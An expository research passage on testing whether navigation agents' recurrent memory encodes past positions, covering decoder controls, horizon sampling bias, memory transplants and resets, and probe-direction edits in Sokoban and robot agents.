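A similar shift occurs between horizons, because long-horizon pairs come only from long episodes. The shift is extreme in the TwoRoom data set, where episodes have at most 101 frames and end early if the program that collected the data reaches its target. This happened in 3,944 of the 10,000 episodes. The other 6,056 ran to the limit, and the program had reached its target in only 91 of them. At a horizon of 25 frames, successful episodes are common. At 100 frames, 98.5% of the usable episodes are failures, and each usable episode supplies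 only one pair, its first and last frames. A graph of decoding error against $k$ would therefore compare short horizons on mostly ordinary routes with a long horizon on routes that nearly all failed.

Singh found this while investigating why the released model reached 84% of goals 25 frames ahead but only 12% to 14% of goals 100 frames ahead. The second test also differs in how its goals were chosen: the planner has to reach the places where a failing program ran out of time.

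A decoder can also fail in a new scene because the hidden states there differ from those it was trained on, even though they contain the position. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, describe this problem for world models that run forward without new observations. They fitted MLP probes to states that the models computed from real observations, and the probes were accurate on those states. The predicted states can drift away from these, so a decoding error many steps ahead may come from the model or from the probe. Their main measure uses no probe and compares each predicted state directly with the state the model computes from the actual observations.

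Distance to the training data gives some warning of this. For each test image, Singh measured how far its vector was from the nearest training image's vector. The median distance was 0.01 for images from the real arena, while training images were typically 2.43 from their nearest neighbours. For images from a simplified 32 × 32 pixel copy of the arena, the distance was 61.03, although the two arenas look nearly the same to a person. Singh had used the copy to test planning with three trained models and had to discard all the results. A position probe did not reveal the problem, because Singh had tested it only on images from the real arena, where its R² stayed at 0.99.

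Researchers could apply the same measurement to hidden states from a new house. If those states are far from the training states, they can fit a second decoder on some episodes in that house and test it on others. If the second decoder succeeds where the original failed, the agent's memory holds the position in a form the original had not learned to decode. Because the second decoder can exploit features of that house, this test can explain a failure but can't replace the original decoder's score in new scenes.

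General knowledge of buildings can have the opposite effect and let a decoder succeed with very little information from the agent's memory. Corridors are straight, rooms are mostly rectangular, and doors lead to other spaces. If the hidden state encodes only that the agent has just followed a wall for some time, a decoder trained on hundreds of houses can guess that the agent came from further back along the wall, and it will often be right, even in a new house. Holding out scenes doesn't remove this advantage, because the same regularities hold in the new scenes, but testing in a different kind of place might. Wijmans and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to a drone in a large forest, where these regularities are missing.

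### What each control rules out

A control is a second decoder that lacks one thing that might explain the main decoder's success. For a fair comparison, the two decoders need the same architecture, training data and tuning.

| Control | What a better score for the real decoder rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled states or shuffled targets | The answers are predictable without any information about the episode | Current inputs alone are enough |
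| Observation-only | Current inputs alone are enough | Any recurrent network would keep as much |
| Untrained network | A random network of the same design keeps as much | Training merely made the current inputs easier to read |

Shuffling the targets is much the same as shuffling the states, since both break the link between a state and its target. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider divide each probe's error by the error of a shuffled-target control, which puts quantities with different units on one scale. They also tested whether probes fail when the information is missing, using models that had to represent the speed of a cart and of the pole attached to it. When a model received three images at a time, the probe's velocity error was 10% or 11% of the control's. With only one image, which cannot show movement, it rose to about 130%. The error can exceed 100% because a probe may fit chance patterns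 in its training data when the states lack the information. When the researchers also supplied the true velocities, the error fell to between 1% and 2%.

A shuffled control can't distinguish memory from current inputs. Suppose many blind agents set off from the origin towards goals in every direction, and a decoder has to predict their displacement over the next 20 steps. Three quarters of them walk 1.8 m straight towards the goal. The rest soon meet a wall and walk 1.8 m at a right angle to the goal's direction.

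A decoder that receives only the goal and the current position can always predict a move of 1.8 m towards the goal. This is exactly right for three quarters of the agents and off by 2.5 m for the others, so the average error is 0.64 m. A decoder trained on shuffled states receives the goal of some other episode, so its best prediction is no movement, which is always off by 1.8 m. Therefore, if the hidden state were just a copy of the agent's latest inputs, with no memory or plan, the real decoder's error would still be 65% lower than the shuffled baseline's.

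For the blind agents, the observation-only control would be an MLP trained on the goal, the current position and heading, and the last action. Adding the number of steps so far would make the control stricter, since a recurrent network can count. Researchers could also give it the last 10, 50 or 100 observations. If predictions from the hidden state were still better than predictions from the last 50 observations, the hidden state would have to contain information from before those observations.

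The untrained-network control is useful at short horizons but very easy to beat at 100 steps, because a randomly initialised LSTM quickly loses old values. The entries of $F_t$, which set how much of each old value the network keeps at each step, are typically near 0.5, so about a millionth of an old value is left after 20 steps. Setting the entries near 0.99 would preserve about 37% of a value over 100 steps and make the control much harder to beat. A trained agent that beat only the ordinary control might just have learned to forget slowly.

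Research on language models offers a control for the decoder's own ability to memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could get the labels right only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the random one. The MLP probes then in common use had low selectivity because they also learned the random labels well. Low selectivity matters less to researchers who, like Pimentel and colleagues, only want to know whether information is present.

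To test whether a decoder can memorise the arena, one could divide the floor into squares and assign each square a random displacement. A decoder that can memorise the arena would learn these displacements from some frames and reproduce them on others. This test would be useful in TwoRoom, where the same places occur in the training and test data, but it wouldn't work with whole houses held out. No decoder could predict random displacements for squares it had never encountered, so all decoders would score at chance and look equally selective. Holding out scenes already prevents a decoder from benefiting from memorised places, but neither method prevents it from using general knowledge about houses.

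### Maps decoded from blind and sighted agents

Wijmans and colleagues reported an untrained-network control for a decoder that maps the house, but not for their position decoders. The map decoder receives the agent's hidden state from the end of an episode and marks each cell of a 96 × 96 grid as free or blocked. The researchers count only cells within 2.5 m of the agent's path. For the control, they moved an untrained agent along the same path and trained a second decoder on its hidden states.

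They scored each decoded map by its overlap with the true map, also called intersection over union. For free space, this is the number of cells that are free on both maps divided by the number that are free on at least one. Overlap averaged 32.5% for the trained blind agents and 12.5% for the untrained ones. The house was new to both the agent and the decoder, so neither could have memorised it.

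The gap between the trained and untrained LSTMs shows that training changed what the LSTM retains or how readable it is, but not that the LSTM stores a map. An untrained LSTM loses nearly everything but the last few steps, so a trained one could do better just by keeping a record of the agent's path, which would already reveal much of the free space around it. The decoder can fill in more from general knowledge of how spaces are laid out. When the agent walks along one wall, for example, the decoder often draws a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The researchers therefore describe the agent's memory as necessary but not sufficient for these predictions. A decoder trained on the full list of past positions would show how good a map the path alone can give.

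The results for sighted agents are mixed. The researchers applied the same method to an agent with a depth camera, using houses from the Gibson collection for both training and testing.

| Memory of the sighted agent | Overlap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained | 42.9% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of free cells and the share of blocked cells that the decoder labels correctly. A decoder that gives every cell the same label always scores 50%. The trained agent is better on this score and slightly worse on overlap.

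This can happen, for example, on a map with 40 free and 60 blocked cells. A decoder that marks every cell as free has an overlap of 40/100, or 40%, and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A second decoder correctly marks 22 of the free cells but wrongly marks 18 of the blocked ones as free. Its overlap is 22/58, or 38%, and its balanced accuracy is 62.5%. The first decoder scores higher on overlap despite having no information about the house. The trained agent's higher balanced accuracy is therefore some evidence that its memory contains information about the layout, though 61.8% is not far above chance.

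Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the experiment gives no convincing evidence either way. They add that a sighted agent might store something sparser than a full map, such as a network of connected places, and use its camera for the details. They suspect that blind agents build maps because their task has no easier solution.

The overlap score's weakness also affects the blind agents' result. The two untrained controls scored 12.5% and 42.9%, a bigger difference than the 20-point gap between the trained and untrained blind agents. The houses and sensors differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 12.5% is clearly not a general chance level for this task. If more than an eighth of the scored cells were free, marking every cell as free would have scored higher than 12.5%. The decoder's loss may discourage that guess, because it weights blocked cells three times as heavily as free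 ones. Without information about a cell, the decoder would mark it as free only if at least 75% of such cells were free. Balanced accuracy for the blind agents, or the score of a map with every cell marked as free, would make the 20-point gap much easier to interpret.

### A protocol for testing a position decoder

1. Divide the scenes into three groups before fitting anything. Use the first to fit the decoder, the second to choose its settings and stopping point, and the third once, for the final score. Keep the agent's training scenes out of the third group.
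2. For each horizon, report how many episodes and scenes supply pairs. Repeat the analysis using only episodes longer than the largest horizon, so that every point on the graph comes from the same routes.
3. Fit the same type of decoder to the hidden states, shuffled states, an untrained network's states and the agent's current inputs. Use the same data and amount of tuning for all of them. In Singh's training logs, position probes on two encoders seemed to differ by about 0.05 in R². When Singh tested both on the same frames with the same method, the difference was 0.0006.
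4. Check the decoder on a known case. Add the true past position to the hidden state and confirm that the decoder finds it.
5. Average the error within each scene first and then across scenes, and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between scenes. Give results for straight and winding paths separately.
6. If the decoder fails in new scenes, measure how far the hidden states there are from the training states. Then fit a fresh decoder in those scenes before concluding that the memory is empty.
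7. Base any claim about memory on the gap between the real decoder and the best control, which will often be the one that receives only the current inputs.

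## Whether the agent uses the position that a decoder finds

A decoder can outperform every control in a new building and still read information that never affects the agent's behaviour. To find out whether the agent uses that information, researchers have to change the hidden state and watch what the agent does next. They have transplanted one agent's memory into another, erased a robot's memory, and edited a network's state along the directions that a probe reads. Such edits are the most direct test, but the main examples so far concern future moves in a puzzle game, not a navigator's past positions.

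### How readable information can sit idle

The blind agents choose among four actions. Their last layer scores each action with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. If the rows of a matrix $V$ hold the four sets of weights, an edit $\Delta h$ changes the current scores by $V\,\Delta h$. This change is close to zero for most directions in the 3,072-dimensional space, because the scores depend on only four weighted sums. If the hidden state stores a past position in directions that don't change these sums, that information can affect the agent only later, by changing how the LSTM updates its state, and it may never have any effect.

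A decoder can also rely mostly on a different copy of the information from the one the agent uses. Suppose two entries of the hidden state both track how far north the agent was 50 steps ago, and the policy uses only the first, which is noisier. A decoder fitted for accuracy might give them weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The smallest edit that moves the decoder's output by 1 m then changes the first entry by only 0.12 and the second by 1.10. The agent would hardly react, even though it uses a record of its past position. An edit that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence about whether the agent uses this information than an edit that changes its behaviour.

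### Giving one agent's memory to another

Wijmans and colleagues transplanted the memory of a blind agent into a second agent with the same sensors and architecture. The first agent walks from a start S to a target T. The second agent then starts at S with the first agent's final hidden state instead of zeros, and must reach T. The test houses are new to both agents, so any advance knowledge of a house must come from the transplanted memory.

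The second agent reached an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. The researchers also trained second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained agent that had been moved along the first agent's path. The second agent with the first agent's memory scored 13 points higher in SPL and 4 points higher in success than either control. The controls must have scored about 72% in SPL, so 13 points is a better estimate of the memory's value than the 22-point gap between the first and second agents.

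Part of the remaining difference comes from the choice of episodes. The researchers dropped the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed, which alone would raise that agent's SPL to about 66%. The second agent also starts with the heading that the first one had on arrival, which may give it some information about the last stretch of the route.

The memory helped the second agent just as much when it started at T and had to return to S. This would be hard to explain if the memory were a stored list of actions to repeat.

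To measure whether the second agent skips detours, the researchers took the average distance from points on the first agent's path to the nearest point on the second agent's path, and subtracted the average distance from points on the second path to the nearest point on the first. For example, the first agent might walk 10 m along a corridor and make a side trip of 4 m out and 4 m back, while the second walks straight down the corridor. The second average is zero because the first agent also walked the whole corridor. Points on the side trip are 2 m from the corridor on average, and the side trip makes up 8 m of the first agent's 18 m path, so the score is 0.89 m. If the second agent repeated the side trip, the score would be zero.

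| Starting memory of the second agent | Detour removal, S to T | Detour removal, T to S |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| From an untrained agent | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| From the trained agent | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The second agent also walked through places that the first had not visited. In episodes where the first agent's path was less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 m away from the first's, and 0.55 m away on the way back from T to S. Wijmans and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory contains inferences about unexplored free space, such as the diagonal of a room whose sides the first agent had followed. Some of those inferences could instead come from the second agent's weights, since it has learned from hundreds of houses that the space between two walls is usually open.

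In a further experiment, the researchers trained a second agent whose position and heading inputs were always zero. It had to infer its location from the transplanted memory and its own actions. It often succeeded when the goal was within 5 m. Returning to S was easier than repeating the route to T, because the agent could make progress by turning round and walking forward.

These experiments show that the final hidden state is useful to a system trained to read it. The second agent went through the same reinforcement learning procedure as the first, but with transplanted memories, so it could learn to read them. In effect, it is a very large decoder that learns from reward instead of position errors.

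These results don't show that the first agent reads its memory in the same way. Its training never required it to walk a route twice. It performs worse when the researchers limit its memory to recent steps, so it does use older observations, but it might use them only to avoid walls it has already hit. A more direct test would return the first agent to S with its weights unchanged and its final memory intact. A shorter second trip would show that it can use the memory without further training. If the second trip weren't shorter, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent has never experienced a sudden jump in position.

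The transplant also moves the whole hidden state, so the second agent may benefit from information about past positions, blocked passages or a rough direction. Its SPL can't show which of these helps.

### Wiping a robot's memory

Janny and colleagues erased their physical robot's memory during its trips by setting the hidden state to zero at regular intervals. Because the memory may contain the goal's coordinates converted to the robot's current pose, they treated the pose at each reset as a new start and redefined the goal relative to it. Their normal procedure already includes a reset when the robot is within 2 m of the goal according to its sensors.

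| When the memory is reset | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Only within 2 m of the goal (normal procedure) | 100% | 63.3% |
| Every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9% |
| Every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9% |
| Every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9% |
| Never | 40% | 32.3% |

The researchers say the success rate fell from 100% to 75% because the robot forgot which areas it had explored and got stuck. The SPL scores fit this explanation. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of successful trips, which was 0.63 under the normal procedure and 0.75 with a reset every 3 seconds. One would expect this increase if the trips that failed were those that needed exploration.

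The test used few episodes, though. The paper labels it as 14 episodes per setting, but 85% of 14 is not a whole number, and all the success rates are possible with 20. With 20 episodes, the results at 30 and 10 seconds differ by one episode, as do those at 10 and 3 seconds. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.047 for 20 versus 15 successes, and p = 0.23 for 20 versus 17. The perfect score may also be partly luck, since the same agent succeeded in 92.5% of 80 other episodes on the robot.

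The effect near the goal is much larger and in the opposite direction. Without the reset in the last 2 m, success fell to 40% (8 of 20 episodes, p ≈ 0.00005 against the normal procedure). Janny and colleagues link this to the fixed goal coordinates and report that a fresh memory keeps the robot from stopping too early. But the reset also gives the robot new goal coordinates measured from a nearby point, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from erasing the old memory.

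Erasing all of a robot's memory shows at most that it needs some of that memory. Feng and colleagues' legged robot allowed a more specific test, because it stored its memory of wall contacts separately from the rest of its state. When only that part was reset, the robot did no better than chance at choosing which way to go at a junction. An ordinary GRU or LSTM has no separate part like this, so researchers have to find the relevant directions in its state before they can erase or edit them.

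### Editing planned moves in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes edits of this kind in a Sokoban agent. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, and each keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The researchers trained linear probes, each with only 160 weights, that take the 32 numbers for one square as input. One probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe can also predict that this will never happen.

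The probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 others. They did far better than observation-only controls, although such controls come close at predicting the agent's next ten actions.

The edit adds a probe's own weights to the agent's state:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the vector of 32 numbers for the square at $(x,y)$, and $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for answer $k$, such as "never" or "down". Adding $w_k$ to $g_{x,y}$ raises the probe's score for that answer by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$. If the agent relies on the same information as the probe, it should change its route.

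To test this, the researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 25 in which it can push one box a short or a long way to a target. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the beginning of the long route until the agent had made that move. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

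| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of vectors. The random vectors' results varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, their success rate averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five sets must have succeeded more than two thirds of the time. Some random disturbances of the short route therefore also send the agent the long way round, perhaps by making the short route look blocked. The clearest result is for the box's route in layer 3, where the probe vectors succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random vectors in 4.1%.

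In the researchers' examples, the edit also changes the rest of the decoded plan, and the agent then follows the new plan. This is much better evidence that the agent uses what the decoder finds than a high probe score is. But it comes from levels built to have one obvious alternative, and the researchers repeated the edits over many steps.

### When a good probe makes a poor edit

Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits on difficult standard levels, using another network with the same design. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that brings a probe's output up to a chosen value $\alpha$:

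$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

The vector $p$ contains the probe's weights. As part of the edit, the researchers set the probe's outputs for the other directions to zero. They then measured how often the agent or box moved in the new direction. Because some directions would make a level unsolvable, they also calculated a best-case score, in which an edit counts as successful if any of the three alternative directions works.

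In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the same network without probes. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, and each of these numbers is called a channel. They inspected all 96 channels in the network and found that many stand for a single planned direction. For example, a high value in one channel at some square means that a box there will go right. They edited these channels directly and scored the result with the best-case method.

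| Planned direction | Probe's F1 score | Probe edit, average | Probe edit, best case | Direct channel edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% | 53.2% |

F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. The probe for the agent's direction had a respectable F1 of 72.3%, but using it to edit the agent's internal state changed the agent's move as intended only 7.1% of the time. The probe for which box the agent would go to next had an F1 of 74.2%, and edits made with it worked 5.5% of the time.

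The network seems to use its record of the agent's direction more than one would conclude from the probe results. Editing the channels directly worked in 53.2% of cases, more than twice the probe's best-case score. The follow-up attributes the difference to the probes, which also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the planned moves. This is the problem of the two copies in a real network. The 53.2% figure may be too low, because the agent's channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included steps when it was.

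Taufeeque and colleagues also erased older information from selected channels. At each step, they set the channels' old values to zero and let the network recompute them from only the previous observation. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold planned paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of erased channels doesn't explain the difference. They also found similar path channels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting weights.

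Edits can also fail because they conflict with the rest of the state. In the earlier experiments, the researchers changed only the square where the box or agent currently stood. Once they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. Edits to a navigator's memory may fail in the same way if many of its numbers encode the same route.

### Steering without decodable coordinates

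Subedi and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in their wheeled robot. Linear probes recovered the goal's position from a layer of a teacher policy, which needs the goal's coordinates as an input. For deployment, they trained a student network to predict that layer's 256 numbers from a camera image and a written instruction such as "Navigate to the chair". The teacher's remaining, frozen layers turn the prediction into wheel commands.

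Linear probes on the student's 256 numbers gave an R² near zero for the goal's coordinates, the distance to the goal and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Yet when the researchers passed the student's and the teacher's numbers through the same frozen layers, the resulting steering directions matched in 84.3% of held-out states. The student reached its target in 90.4% of episodes in the training room and 80.5% in a new room.

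The student's training explains how this can happen. One part of its loss penalises differences between its numbers and the teacher's, while another penalises differences between the resulting actions:

$$\lVert \pi(\hat z) - \pi(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the teacher's vector, $\hat z$ is the student's, and $\pi$ is the frozen part of the policy. The student can lower this term by steering correctly without reproducing the coordinates. With only the penalty on the numbers, it succeeded in 49.0% of episodes in the training room. Adding the action penalty raised this to 57.0%. The full loss also has a term that matches each student vector to the right teacher vector, and it raised the success rate to 90.4%.

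The student's steering was far from an exact match to the teacher's, with a correlation between their wheel speeds of 0.56 for the left wheel and 0.60 for the right. The near-zero R² also applies only to linear probes. The frozen layers are non-linear, so an MLP probe might recover the goal's position from the same vector. Still, a researcher who had only the linear scores would have wrongly concluded that the student could not steer towards a goal. Similarly, a failed position decoder does not by itself show that an agent cannot navigate.

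### An edit that would test past positions

For a linear decoder of past displacement, $\hat d = A h + b$, the natural test is to move the decoded position by a chosen amount $\delta$ and see whether the agent's route changes to match. The edit should leave the agent's present position and heading alone. If a second linear decoder with weights $B$ reads those, the smallest suitable change is

$$\Delta h = C^\top (C C^\top)^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} \delta \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix}$$

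This moves the output of the first decoder by exactly $\delta$ and doesn't change the output of the second, if no row of $C$ is a linear combination of the others.

The test must also give the agent a choice that depends on where it has been. Suppose a blind agent has walked into a dead end on the left of a junction and come back. The edit moves the decoded past position from the left branch to the right one. If the agent uses this information to choose a branch, it should now avoid the right branch and try the left one again. Random edits of the same length should not have this effect, and neither should edits to the decoded position for a time when the agent was elsewhere. A separately trained decoder should also give the new position, to confirm that the edit's effect on decoding isn't specific to the first decoder.

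The agent could pass this test only if it avoids dead ends by remembering where it has been. If it stores the blocked passage itself, changing a past position may have no effect, and the researchers would have to edit a decoded wall instead. They could also swap in the corresponding part of a real hidden state from an episode in which the agent had explored the right branch. This would be less likely to create contradictions than an artificial shift.

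Nobody appears to have published such an edit for a navigation agent's decoded past positions. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders for the blind agents' past and future positions but did not use them to edit the hidden state. Their decoders are MLPs, which have no single direction to edit along, so the test would need either a linear decoder that works well enough or a search for a suitable edit at each step. Janny and colleagues had linear predictors of the robot's future pose, but only erased the robot's memory and did not use the predictors to edit it.

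It would be easier to start with the foraging agents, because ridge regression already recovers their position and they have to track it themselves. If an edit made the decoded present position 5 cells further east, an agent that uses this position to return to a remembered food patch outside its view should end up about 5 cells too far west. We would learn little from the same edit in the blind agents, because their sensor supplies the correct position again at the next step.
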